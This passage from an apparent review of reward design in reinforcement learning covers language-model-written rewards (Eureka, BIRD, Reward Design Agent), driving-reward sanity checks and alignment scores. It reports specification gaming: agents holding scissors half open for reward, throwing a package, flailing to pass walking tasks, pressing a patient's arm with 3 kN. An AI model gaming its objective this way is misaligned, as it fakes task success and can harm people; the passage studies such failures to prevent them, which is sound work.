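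An experiment could separate these causes by giving the flat function two more inputs, the last item delivered and the current option, and prompting for one rule at a time. If the flat rewards then did as well as the hierarchical ones, memory and prompting would explain the difference; if not, the separation into levels would matter in its own right. Qian and colleagues compared hierarchical rewards only with flat ones that had neither input. Given Rescue World's state variables, a prompt that suggested "food first" to the model would probably have raised the flat score for order well above 12.5%.

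A newer language model would probably make fewer coding errors than GPT-4o, which might narrow the gap in Kitchen. But the iTHOR state does not contain the last delivery, so a newer model still could not write a flat function that reads it from the state.

### Options chosen in advance

All three experiments took place in simulation, where it is always clear which option is running and when it has ended. If a physical robot drops an egg halfway to the sink, its designer has to decide whether "place an egg" has ended and what the next high-level decision should treat as the previous option. Lee's Reward Design Agent (2026) also breaks tasks into parts, but uses a model to observe the robot's attempts, find mistakes and revise the reward. L2HR has no such step, though Qian and colleagues suggest adding human feedback or automated revision.

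The designers also supplied the options, which closely matched the requirements. The rule in Rescue World was about food and medicine, and each had its own option. If a commander asked for insulin before bandages, $\tilde r_H$ could not represent the request, because both would fall under "deliver medical supplies". Someone would have to define new options and train low-level policies for them.

Agents can learn options themselves, but Jiang and colleagues report that options learned only from the final task reward are often degenerate without careful tuning, and that the approach scales poorly to complex environments. Learned options may also have no obvious names, which would make it hard for a person or a language model to write a rule about them. Qian and colleagues leave for future work the joint problem of finding options and designing their rewards.

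## Reward functions written by language models

In Qian and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote the specification rewards as short programs. A language model can also replace the reward function and score the agent's behaviour directly. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides the field into models that supply reward values and models that write code to calculate them. Both approaches date from 2023, and researchers still use them.

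### Models that score behaviour

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to reward agents for behaving as a particular person wanted. They prompted it with a description of the task, the person's wishes and what the agent had just done, and asked whether the agent had satisfied those wishes. A small program turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

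Describing an example to a language model is useful when a requirement is hard to put into a formula. In a salary negotiation, for example, one employee may want a stubborn agent and another a versatile one. It isn't clear how to calculate versatility, but a person can describe one versatile negotiation and explain what was good about it.

In one test, an agent played the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. The agent had to learn to reject the offers that its user would reject, such as those below 30% of the total. GPT-3 judged offers accurately after seeing one example with a short explanation. Without the explanation, its accuracy dropped by about 32% on average. In a pilot study, ten people rated agents trained on their own wishes as significantly closer to what they wanted than agents trained on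 different wishes.

These games are short, and Kwon and colleagues saved money by collecting many of GPT-3's answers in batches and reusing them as rewards. Training a robot may take millions of steps. In *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found it too slow to query a model at every step, so they used a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, for only the first 200,000 of 50 million steps.

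Their model looks at successive camera images and estimates the robot's progress $p_t$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is the increase in the highest estimate so far:

$$r_t = \hat p_{t+1} - \hat p_t, \qquad \hat p_{t+1} = \max(\hat p_t,\ p_{t+1}).$$

If the model briefly mistakes something else for the laptop the robot is looking for, its progress estimates might be 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2. The robot then earns a reward of 0.8 without making that progress, and earns no more until its actual progress exceeds 0.9. Yong and colleagues remove such peaks by comparing each estimate with the median of its neighbours. After the short first phase, they train the robot on task success and a bonus for choosing actions confidently. On unfamiliar tasks, the robot succeeded up to 10 percentage points more often than with earlier fine-tuning methods.

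### Models that write reward code

A language model writes a reward program once, and the simulator can then run it millions of times without further calls to the model. An engineer can also read the program. However, it can only use quantities that the simulator measures, so "versatile" would again need a formula.

The first systems limited what the language model could write. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), the model follows a template to rewrite the user's instruction as a description of the desired motion. Given a second prompt, the model turns that description into code that sets the weights of reward terms engineers wrote in advance. A planning program then chooses movements that earn high reward, without training a policy, and the user can type corrections.

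*Text2Reward* (2023) removed the fixed reward terms and had a language model write the whole reward function from an instruction, such as "push the chair to the marked position", and a compact description of the environment. A person can then watch the trained policy and comment on it, and the model revises the code.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated the revisions as well. It gave GPT-4 a task description and the parts of the simulator's code that define the state and actions. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, the system trained a policy on each, and GPT-4 then wrote 16 new versions of the best one. Each search lasted five rounds. Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. The training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, so they did not favor Eureka's.

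Eureka also did much better than Language to Rewards on the more complicated tasks. But Ma and colleagues' version of the older method wrote only 16 rewards per search, while Eureka wrote 80, so some of Eureka's advantage may come from having more attempts.

One of the reward functions they print shows why it is worth reading the code. It trains a robot hand to rotate an object, and GPT-4 added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. When the angular speed $v$ is above 0.5, the function subtracts

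$$0.2\, e^{-5(v - 0.5)}.$$

The penalty is 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 but only 0.001 at 1.5, so the hand loses less by spinning the object fast than by spinning it moderately. This is probably the opposite of what the penalty was for. An engineer could spot this in the formula, but a search that measures only how well the hand completes its task may never reveal it.

### One round of iterative reward design

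Eureka and its successors automate the human designer's usual trial and error, a process called iterative reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, illustrates the process with a run of Eureka on a simulated robot arm that has to press a button:

1. **Generate.** The language model wrote eight reward functions.
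2. **Check.** A program tested whether the functions worked as code. All eight passed.
3. **Train.** The system trained a policy on each function for one million steps.
4. **Evaluate.** The best policy pressed the button in 89% of trials, and the worst never did.
5. **Select.** Eureka kept the reward function behind the best policy.
6. **Revise.** The model received a record of how each part of that reward had changed during training, and used it to write an improved version.

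The range from 0% to 89% explains why these methods use so much computing time on training. The same model wrote all eight functions for the same task, and all were valid programs, so the check could not distinguish the useless one from the best. Some methods try to screen the candidates further. CARD, for example, keeps recordings of earlier attempts and rejects any new reward function that fails to score the successful attempts above the failed ones.

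The record in the last step gives the model more information than a success rate would. If the part of the reward for reaching the button rises during training but the part for pressing it stays at zero, the arm is reaching the button but not pressing it. The model can then change only the pressing part.

Designers can also change how the system evaluates and selects rewards. *REvolve* (2024) is for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to measure. People compare pairs of videos, and the results give each reward function a rating like a chess player's. REvolve maintains several groups of reward functions, rather than a single winner, and combines parts of the better ones. The language model is also given people's written criticisms.

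In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep a pool of individual reward terms instead of whole functions. If none of a round's new versions performs well enough, their system goes back to the previous pool. They report results 25.2% better than earlier methods on locomotion tasks and 6.6% better on manipulation.

### Packages thrown, scissors half open

Most of these methods select rewards by task success, which may not measure how the agent succeeded. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) specified that a humanoid robot should walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package to the target.

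Eureka received the same written instruction, but it chose between rewards by success rate, which counts both a throw and a gentle push as successes if the package arrives. The language model revised the rewards using only numbers from training.

Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent adds a vision-language model that evaluates videos of the trained policies. It divides the instruction into subtasks, scores each video from 0 to 1 on each subtask, and explains each score. The system keeps the reward function with the highest average score, and the model uses the explanations to revise the subtasks and the code.

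In one round, the robot leaned its torso against the package instead of using both hands. The model gave it 0.5 for hand contact, and the revised reward multiplied the points for moving the package forward by

$$c = \min(c_{\text{left}},\ c_{\text{right}}),$$

where $c_{\text{left}}$ and $c_{\text{right}}$ measure the contact of each hand. If one hand scores 0.8 and the other 0.1, the robot gets only a tenth of the points for moving the package. A package in the air earns none. HPRS uses multiplication in the same way, to make comfort count only when the agent is safe.

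Early in the search, the robot already delivered the package reliably, but its score for following the instruction, which Lee and colleagues call alignment, was only 0.30. By the end, alignment had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. If the search had stopped at the first successful policy, it would have kept one that made the robot lean.

Across four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent averaged 0.70 for alignment and Eureka 0.47, while Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the gap in alignment was much smaller, at 0.95 to 0.87. To find out what made the difference, Lee and colleagues added the parts of their system to Eureka one at a time, on the package task and a task of plugging in a charger:

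| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Plus training that starts from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Plus analysis of the videos | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Plus subtasks (the full system) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Nearly all the gain in alignment came from the videos. However, the Reward Design Agent selects rewards using one vision-language model's judgments, and another such model, GPT-4.1, produced the alignment scores. GPT-4.1 may miss the same errors as the first model and overrate the result. The thrown package is visible in the video, so that evidence doesn't depend on the scores.

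An agent can also earn high reward without completing the task. In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happened on 20 tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands. They found this behavior, which they call specification gaming, with 10.4% of Eureka's reward functions and 4.7% of those from URDP, a later method that searches more efficiently. In one case, the hands had to open a pair of scissors, and the agent earned reward for every moment the scissors were open. It held them slightly open and kept earning reward without finishing the task. With a further 21.2% of Eureka's reward functions and 12.6% of URDP's, the agent learned almost nothing.

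These percentages leave out agents that complete the task in an unwanted way. A robot that throws its package to the target would count as a success, so the share of rewards that lead to unwanted behaviour could be considerably higher.

Yang and colleagues try to prevent reward gaming before training starts. They vary the weights of many reward terms on a set of practice tasks and estimate which terms cause success. For a new task, they tell the language model to give a weight of zero to any term with no causal path to the task score. Agents trained with the resulting rewards averaged 85% success on six new tasks, without any revision of the rewards.

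This rule could do harm for behaviour specifications, though. Keeping away from a stool doesn't help a robot deliver an egg, so the method would tend to remove a penalty for going near the stool. Gupta and colleagues' outer loop had the same weakness. MLREF may have it to a lesser degree, since it sets each term's weight partly by how closely the term tracks task performance during training.

### Fourteen methods in one framework

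Published results for these methods are hard to compare because each team used its own tasks, language model and training settings. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* presents BIRD, a common framework with versions of 14 published methods. The researchers compared six of them on 21 simulated tasks, which included walking, opening drawers and feeding a patient. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, wrote all the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, while the sixth, CARD, trained only four.

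REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the Reward Design Agent did best on the humanoid tasks. Otherwise, no method consistently beat another by a clear margin. This version of REvolve used an automatic score instead of human comparisons, so its good result is better evidence for its search method than for the value of human preferences. CARD did worse than the others, but the gap was smaller than expected given how much less training it used.

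The researchers then tested 30 design choices by adding them to Eureka, CARD and the Reward Design Agent where they applied. Four clearly helped:

- evaluating the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the version at the end of training;
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the model;
- using task success to score candidates;
- showing the model the last four turns of the search.

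If none of the 30 choices had any effect, fewer than one on average would look clearly helpful by chance, so the four that did are probably not all flukes. Some of the other 26 may also help. Results varied widely across the nine tasks, so the experiment, which averaged over them, could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The researchers also built two methods of their own by trying 24 combinations of mostly simple changes to the Reward Design Agent. ERA-U selects rewards with a vision-language model. ERA-S is identical except that it selects them with the *reference reward*, the reward function supplied with each environment and hidden from the model that writes the new ones. ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, even when the tasks used to develop them were excluded.

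Further rounds of revision did not make the written rewards more like the reference reward. Across 40 combinations of four methods and the ten robot-arm tasks, the difference from the reference reward shrank significantly in one and grew in ten. Rewards closer to the reference did not lead to better scores either, which can happen because many reward functions share the same best policy. A high score therefore does not show that the model has found the reward the designers had in mind.

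### Ratings of completion and naturalness

All these comparisons measure the agents' benchmark scores. To see whether the behaviour was also what a person would want, two BIRD researchers rated 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged *completion*, whether the agent did the task, and *naturalness*, whether it did so in the way they expected.

The two raters agreed more about completion than about naturalness. The rank correlation between their ratings, which is 1 when two people put the clips in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. The raters had only 24 clips in common for completion and 17 for naturalness. A standard approximation gives plausible ranges for the true correlations of 0.63 to 0.93 for completion and 0.07 to 0.82 for naturalness, so the difference between them is uncertain.

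Krippendorff's alpha, which also counts one rater's consistently higher scores as disagreement, is similarly lower for naturalness (0.57) than for completion (0.74). Yet the raters gave identical scores to 53% of the shared clips for naturalness and only 42% for completion, possibly because many clips looked about equally unnatural. Two raters can then give nearly the same scores but rank the clips differently.

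The clearest results came from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. The raters watched 67 trained policies for walking and crawling. Nine had earned more than 75% of the reference reward's threshold for success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed wildly as they moved. To check that this was not just a quirk of training, the researchers programmed two absurd policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies.

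In another environment, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, which is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

The study is too small to establish how common such behaviour is. The two raters knew the study's purpose and may not share other people's expectations. They also chose clips to cover a wide range of scores, so the proportions in the sample don't show how often a method produces unnatural behaviour. They rated 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings low on naturalness, but a random sample might give a different share. The results also can't be used to rank the methods by naturalness.

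A single clear case is enough to show that an agent can score highly and still behave badly. The two strongest cases depend very little on the raters' taste. One is a measurement of the force on the patient's arm, and the other is a set of policies that earned the reference reward for walking by hopping and rocking instead of walking normally.

### What a short description leaves open

A task description usually gives the goal but few details about how to carry it out. "Scratch the patient's arm" contains no limit on force, so the language model has to guess whether to include one, what it should be and how heavily to weight it against reaching the itch. Candidate reward functions may differ in these guesses, and the search chooses between them by task score, which can put those that restrict force more at a disadvantage.

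The rescue robot, for instance, earned nearly the same task reward whether or not it followed its rules. A search that selects for the highest task reward would not favor a robot that followed them, and might discard it for one that finished a step sooner. L2HR reduces this problem by leaving the final choice to a person.

The BIRD researchers hypothesize that stronger search methods will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. This is plausible because a better search is more likely to find an odd way of scoring well if one exists.

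The easiest fix is to write a longer description. DrEureka, an extension of Eureka for physical robots, prompts the model for stable, smooth motion. But the thrown package shows that a good description can fail if the requirement affects only what the model writes and not which candidate the system keeps.

### Feedback about manner

A person's written comments, which Text2Reward and Eureka both accept, are the most direct form of feedback. If someone writes "Stop throwing the package," the model can add a reward term for hand contact, provided that the simulator measures it. This takes human attention, because a search of five rounds with eight candidates each produces 40 policies to review, and any fault that nobody notices stays in the reward.

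Comparisons are useful when people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily describe it, as in REvolve's driving task. They are less useful when every candidate has the same fault. For example, if all eight robots throw the package, a person can only choose among throws. REvolve's written criticisms help here because people can use them to explain what the model should change. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of candidates, since eight candidates form 28 pairs.

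A vision-language model can process far more videos than a person can watch, but video doesn't show everything. The BIRD raters' judgements of completion had a rank correlation with the benchmark score of 0.78 on the simple robot-arm tasks but only 0.36 on the patient-care tasks, partly because the raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient. A model given only the same images will probably have the same difficulty.

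The vision-language model in the study was also least accurate when it had to distinguish good policies from very good ones, which a search has to do more often as its policies improve. For policies with high benchmark scores, its completion ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters.

The BIRD researchers recommend giving such a model the information it needs to judge the task, such as speed for a running robot. For the scratching robot, that would include contact forces. Their own ERA-U gives the model state data as well as images, but it did not achieve consistent success and naturalness on the patient-care and humanoid tasks. One likely reason is that ERA-U still asks the model to rate completion, so a force of 3 kilonewtons may not affect the rating unless the model is also asked whether that force is acceptable.

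A reward that includes force can still give an unsafe policy a high score. The reference reward for the patient-care tasks had terms for contact force, yet the scratching policy scored well on it. A designer could instead take a maximum force from a safety standard for robots that work near people and reject any policy that ever exceeds it, because a limit on the average force would still allow an occasional injury.

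## How designers get rewards wrong, and how errors are caught

Engineers designed rewards by trial and error long before language models automated the process. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had written their most recent reward function this way. Trial and error catches faults that appear with the training algorithm in use and in the environments the designer happens to try, but it can easily miss others.

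### Rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and studied ten in detail. The teams behind eight of the ten explained how they had arrived at their reward, and all eight had started with a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers fully described its learning problem, meaning the reward function, discount factor, conditions that end an episode and length of a time step. Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details of the other nine by correspondence, so readers could not have checked those rewards from the papers alone.

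They propose eight sanity checks for rewards. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Problem to look for | Example from driving |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from an erratic driver |
| A ranking that nearly everyone would reject | Crashing halfway earns more than staying parked |
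| Too much tolerance of risk | A few kilometres of progress make up for a collision |
| A loophole that agents learn | A car drives in circles to collect reward for progress |
| A missing outcome | The reward ignores passenger comfort, so harsh braking costs nothing |
| An outcome counted twice | Penalties for collisions and for repairs both charge for damage to the car |
| Tuning by trial and error | The weights suit the one algorithm that the designer used |
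| An incomplete description | The paper omits the discount factor |

In the first check, Knox and colleagues follow the textbook advice to reward outcomes and not ways of achieving them. A behaviour specification can still pass, because the behaviour may itself be the outcome the customer wants, as when a customer asks a robot to keep out of hazard zones. The check is meant to catch hints, which a designer rewards only because they usually go with good performance. In 13 of the 19 papers, designers rewarded hints, such as staying near the centre of the lane. In one of these papers, a car on a racetrack missed the fastest line because it was rewarded for staying near the centre of the track.

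For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. They could estimate the returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

### How much progress is worth one collision?

The other two reward functions passed that test but failed the third check, which measures how much risk a reward makes worthwhile. The designer looks for the probability $p$ of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns:

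$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

Suppose a reward function gives 10 points per kilometre and subtracts 450 for a collision. A successful trip of 10 km earns 100 points, a crash halfway earns $50 - 450 = -400$, and staying parked earns 0. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of a successful trip is $p = 0.8$, or four successful trips for every crash. Those four trips and the half-finished fifth total 45 km, so this reward favours driving over staying parked for any car that averages more than 45 km per collision.

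With a simple reward like this one, the designer can get the same answer by dividing the collision penalty by the reward per kilometre ($450 / 10 = 45$ km). Keeping a car parked unless it can drive 500,000 km between collisions would require a penalty of 5 million points, which few people tuning weights by hand would arrive at.

Knox and colleagues compared the nine published rewards with accident rates for American drivers. Even the strictest reward favored driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but the gap is so large that the comparison would hold even if the estimate were far off.

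A designer might defend a low crash penalty because it helps the agent learn. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. Either way, the designer keeps a separate record of the reward that describes good driving. Eight of the ten papers definitely used shaping, which adds rewards to guide learning, and none of the eight separated those added rewards from the reward that describes good driving.

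### Thirty practitioners and a thirsty agent

Booth and colleagues watched people design rewards for a much simpler task, a version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water grid. The agent has 200 steps, and its score is again the number of steps without hunger. All 30 participants had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth, and 17 were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a training algorithm, its settings and a reward value for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

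All but one of the designers added something to the score to make their reward, even though every available algorithm could have learned from the score alone.

To test whether a reward was valid, the experimenters calculated the best policy for it directly, so bad luck in training could not affect the result. They then checked whether this policy achieved the highest possible true score. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed with food and water in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed with them in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had submitted a reward that was wrong in at least one layout of a very small grid.

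The main cause was a misunderstanding of what a reward is. Most participants (83%) at some point set the numbers by rating how good each condition was to be in, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. These are reasonable ratings of the four conditions, but the agent adds them up over time. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water and thirst returns ten steps after a drink. A trip to the food then earns $9 \times 0.3$ on the way out, 1 for a single meal and $9 \times (-1)$ on the way back, for a total of −5.3. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking for the same 19 steps earns 5.7. The best policy under this reward is to drink indefinitely and never eat.

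Booth and colleagues also looked for *overfitting*, where a reward works well in one training set-up but badly in others. They trained three standard algorithms on every reward that a participant had tried, and counted the final choice as overfitted if an earlier attempt clearly beat it with at least one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One of them abandoned a reward that scored a total of 138,092 during training and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

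The 68% is probably too high as a measure of harm. With three algorithms and several earlier attempts, the final choice had many chances to be beaten, and the test ignored the algorithm the participant had picked.

Their computer experiments are stronger evidence. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.07, so a reward function's success at one discount factor barely predicted its success at the other. Some of the variation was due to chance, since each result averaged only ten agents. But when they retrained the most extreme cases 1,000 times, the differences remained.

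This also qualifies the lesson of Singh and colleagues' experiment, because a penalty that helps one learner may do nothing for another. Their best reward penalised a hungry agent slightly for also being thirsty, but in Booth and colleagues' version, the best reward at a discount factor of 0.99 gave a hungry agent −0.05 whether or not it was thirsty.

### Scoring a reward against a person's rankings

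The crash and the parked car are a single pair of trips. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use many pairs and turn the comparison into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. For each pair of runs, a person says which is better, and a program calculates which has the higher return. The score is

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}},$$

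where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts the pairs that are tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ those that only the person considers tied. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Take the simplified rescue robot again, with 10 points for a delivery, a charge of 0.1 per step and a hazard penalty of 0.5, which no longer suited every map. A supervisor compares five pairs of runs:

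| The supervisor prefers | To | Returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route, 10 steps | 6 steps with 2 hazard cells | 9.0 and 8.4 | Agree |
| Safe route, 30 steps | 6 steps with 2 hazard cells | 7.0 and 8.4 | Disagree |
| Safe route, 30 steps | Stopping at once | 7.0 and 0 | Agree |
| Safe route, 15 steps | 10 steps with 1 hazard cell | 8.5 and 8.5 | Tied under the reward |
| Delivering across 10 hazard cells in 12 steps, the only route | Stopping at once | 3.8 and 0 | Agree |

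With three agreements, one disagreement and one tie, the score is

$$\sigma = \frac{3 - 1}{\sqrt{(3+1+1)(3+1)}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.45.$$

The designer gets this number without training a policy or knowing the correct reward. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it, as long as both runs in each pair start from the same situation.

However, the score counts every pair equally, no matter how serious the mistake. If the designer raises the hazard penalty to 1.3, the reward matches the supervisor's ranking on the first four pairs. On the fifth, delivering now earns −4.2, which is worse than stopping. The score rises to $(4-1)/5 = 0.6$, even though the robot no longer delivers on the hardest map. Similarly, in Muslimani and colleagues' own example, a reward that ranks a 10% risk of crashing above staying parked scores 0.67 because it matches a sensible person's ranking on the other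 five pairs. Checking which pairs the reward ranks wrongly is safer than relying on the total score.

The score also cannot detect faults in parts of the environment that none of the runs cover. Muslimani and colleagues recommend runs that differ visibly in behaviour, and collected theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. On the thirsty-agent task, scores from 12 runs closely matched scores from 1,200. The method also assumes that the person's rankings are correct. This assumption is less safe for style than for success, since even the two BIRD raters seemed to agree less about naturalness than about completion.

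In a first study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made reward functions for the thirsty agent. They picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the scores. Most preferred a third version, which added a plot of the runs that the person and the reward function ranked differently.

### Tuning a lunar lander

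Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 other practitioners to set the weights for the eight features of a reward for Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. The features included the change in distance to the pad, the use of each engine, and crashing.

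One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and each participant saw 15 of these pairs. After every change of weights, all eleven participants could see the return of both runs in each pair. Six of them also saw the alignment score, which summarizes this information.

| | With the score (6 people) | Without (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Landings on the pad, average | 0.63 | 0.20 |
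| Workload, average rating | 2.81 | 4.07 |
| Changes to the weights, average | 44 | 50 |

These averages match the paper's individual results, but its introduction gives a figure of 40 changes, which fits neither group. The drop in workload is statistically significant, but the number of changes fell only slightly, so the score made the work feel easier without making it much shorter.

The landing result is fragile. Without the score, four of the five rewards produced no landings on the pad and the fifth succeeded 99% of the time, so the average success rate of 0.20 comes entirely from one person's reward. The reported p-value of 0.042 is from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.08.

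In the individual results, all three rewards that scored below 0.6 failed completely, and all four above 0.7 produced at least some landings. Between 0.61 and 0.68, two rewards landed the craft almost every time and two never did. One participant rewarded only safe landings. This reward scored 0.73, but agents trained on it landed on the pad in only 17% of attempts, probably because they rarely landed safely by accident and so had little to learn from. The score doesn't capture this difficulty because it only measures whether a reward ranks runs correctly.

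Some failures had simpler causes. Two participants gave the distance feature the wrong sign, so their agents earned reward for moving away from the pad. Another gave 20 points for crashing. Checking the return of one good and one bad run, term by term, would have exposed all three errors.

### Learning the weights from rankings

Since people still needed dozens of adjustments, Muslimani and colleagues also let an algorithm choose the weights. The alignment score changes in jumps as pairs switch from disagreement to agreement, which makes it unsuitable for gradient-based training. They replaced it with a smooth version, *Soft-TAC*:

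$$\tilde\sigma = \text{average of } \; y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big),$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two runs, $y$ is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if the person prefers the second, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the curve rises. Training adjusts the weights to increase this average.

Soft-TAC gives little weight to pairs that the reward gets badly wrong, which helps if those pairs are labelling mistakes. The usual loss for learning from preferences, which HERON also uses, gives them much more. Suppose the run that the person rejected has a return 5 points higher than the other. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the difference in returns then has a magnitude of about 0.99, compared with about 0.0002 for Soft-TAC with $\alpha = 1$.

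Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for very large $\alpha$, random labeling mistakes do not change the best reward as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong. They also assume that some reward in the chosen family fits all the true preferences. Their experiments used $\alpha = 1$, so the guarantee applies only loosely to those results.

In Lunar Lander, agents trained with Soft-TAC's rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, against 50% for the usual loss, a difference that could easily be chance. The results were clearer in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. To train a fast driver, the researchers ranked recorded laps by time and used the ranking to learn one reward weight, for progress along the track. Soft-TAC produced a weight of 7.0 and the usual loss produced 0.5, compared with 1.0 in the game's existing reward. Averaged over 552 cars, the best laps took 270.7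 seconds with Soft-TAC, 277.7 with the usual loss and 276.0 with the existing reward. The researchers did not compare Soft-TAC with a designer trying a few larger weights by hand, which might have worked as well.

For aggressive and timid driving, people ranked videos of races, and Soft-TAC learned two reward weights, one for overtaking and one for collisions. For the timid style, it set the collision penalty to 2.4 instead of the usual 0.5, and the cars collided less, left the track less often and finished further back. The aggressive agents collided more than agents trained on the existing reward, but didn't finish significantly higher. Few people could specify a driving style like this in numbers, but 118 comparisons were enough to produce two clearly different drivers.

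### Treating the written reward as evidence

Rankings can only correct a reward for situations that appear in the recorded runs. *Inverse reward design*, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is meant for situations the designer never considered. The agent assumes that the written reward produces good behaviour in the training environment, but not necessarily in others.

Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights that would express what the designer wants, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. An agent that follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$ encounters each feature a certain number of times on average, and $\tilde\phi$ is the list of these averages. The method assumes that

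$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\big).$$

In words, designers are more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in training is good by their true standards. The number $\beta$ represents the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible $w^*$.

In their main example, a robot has to reach a target across dirt and grass, and encounters lava only after deployment. The training maps contain no lava, so lava's entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero. Lava's true weight is multiplied by this zero, so it doesn't affect the probability of the written reward. The designer's reward is therefore no evidence about lava, even if it explicitly gives lava a weight of zero, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

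Suppose that reaching the target earns 10 points and each step costs 0.1. The short route takes 6 steps and crosses two lava cells, and the detour takes 12 steps. The robot considers three possible weights for lava equally likely:

| True weight of a lava cell | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 29.4 | 8.8 |
| 0 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| −10 | −10.6 | 8.8 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally uses the middle row and walks into the lava. A robot that averages the three rows also walks into the lava, because the short route averages 9.4. Uncertainty alone therefore does not protect the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

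The same caution would make the robot walk round the unfamiliar cells even if they held gold, with a true weight of +10, and it would lose 20.6 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that a robot will often do better to ask its designer about whatever it is uncertain of.

In their simulations, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava when it had a sensor reading for lava. It did nearly as well in a harder version, where it received 50 raw measurements per cell, none of which stood for lava. When the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier instead, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

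The assumption about designers partly fits Booth and colleagues' participants. Most of their rewards were right in the easy layout and many failed in the hard one, which is consistent with the method. But five of the 30 were wrong even in the easy layout. The participants' mistakes also had a common cause, the habit of rating each condition separately, whereas the formula treats errors as random. The 2017 experiments did not test this part of the model because no person wrote the rewards.

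### One environment at a time

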